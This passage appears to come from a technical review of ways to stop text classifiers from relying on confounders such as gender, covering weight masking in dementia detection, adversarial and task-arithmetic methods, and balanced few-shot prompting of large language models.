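They trained the gender model on healthy speakers only. Otherwise it could have learned to use signs of dementia as clues to gender, as an adversary can when it isn't given the dementia label.

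In one experiment on picture descriptions, the classifier was trained at α = 0.2 and tested at α = 5. Without masking, the false-positive rates for women and men differed by 0.23. Zeroing 10% of the weights on both lists reduced the gap to 0.03, while the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Zeroing the whole gender list harmed dementia detection more.

The errors became much more even between women and men, but the classifier did not get better at detecting dementia under the shift. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, by contrast, downsampling did improve performance. The experiment was also small, with one transcript from each of 290 speakers, so Sheng and colleagues had to reuse transcripts to fill samples of 480 for training, 120 for validation and 150 for testing. They acknowledge that the duplicates weaken the findings.

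Dual Filter gave a better trade-off between performance and the gap in false positives than two methods that add small trainable modules to the network. The developer can also try many values of k, or of λ in task arithmetic, on the same two fine-tuned models, whereas an adversary has to be retrained for each new value of its own λ.

### Classifying with a prompt

A developer can also skip training and ask a large language model to classify each text from written instructions. The model never receives the developer's training data, so it can't learn that data's link between label and confounder. It may still have learned a similar link in pretraining, such as an association between one dialect and abusive language. The Llama 2 results don't show how serious this problem is, because the model was used only to supply embeddings to a logistic regression trained on confounded notes.

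Labelled examples in the prompt could bring the link back. If a developer drew ten smokers and ten non-smokers at random from the smoking data, about eight of the smokers and two of the non-smokers would be women. Balancing takes almost no effort here, since the developer can choose five examples from each of the four combinations of gender and smoking status. The developer could then use a labelled test set with all four combinations to check whether the model's errors still depend on gender.
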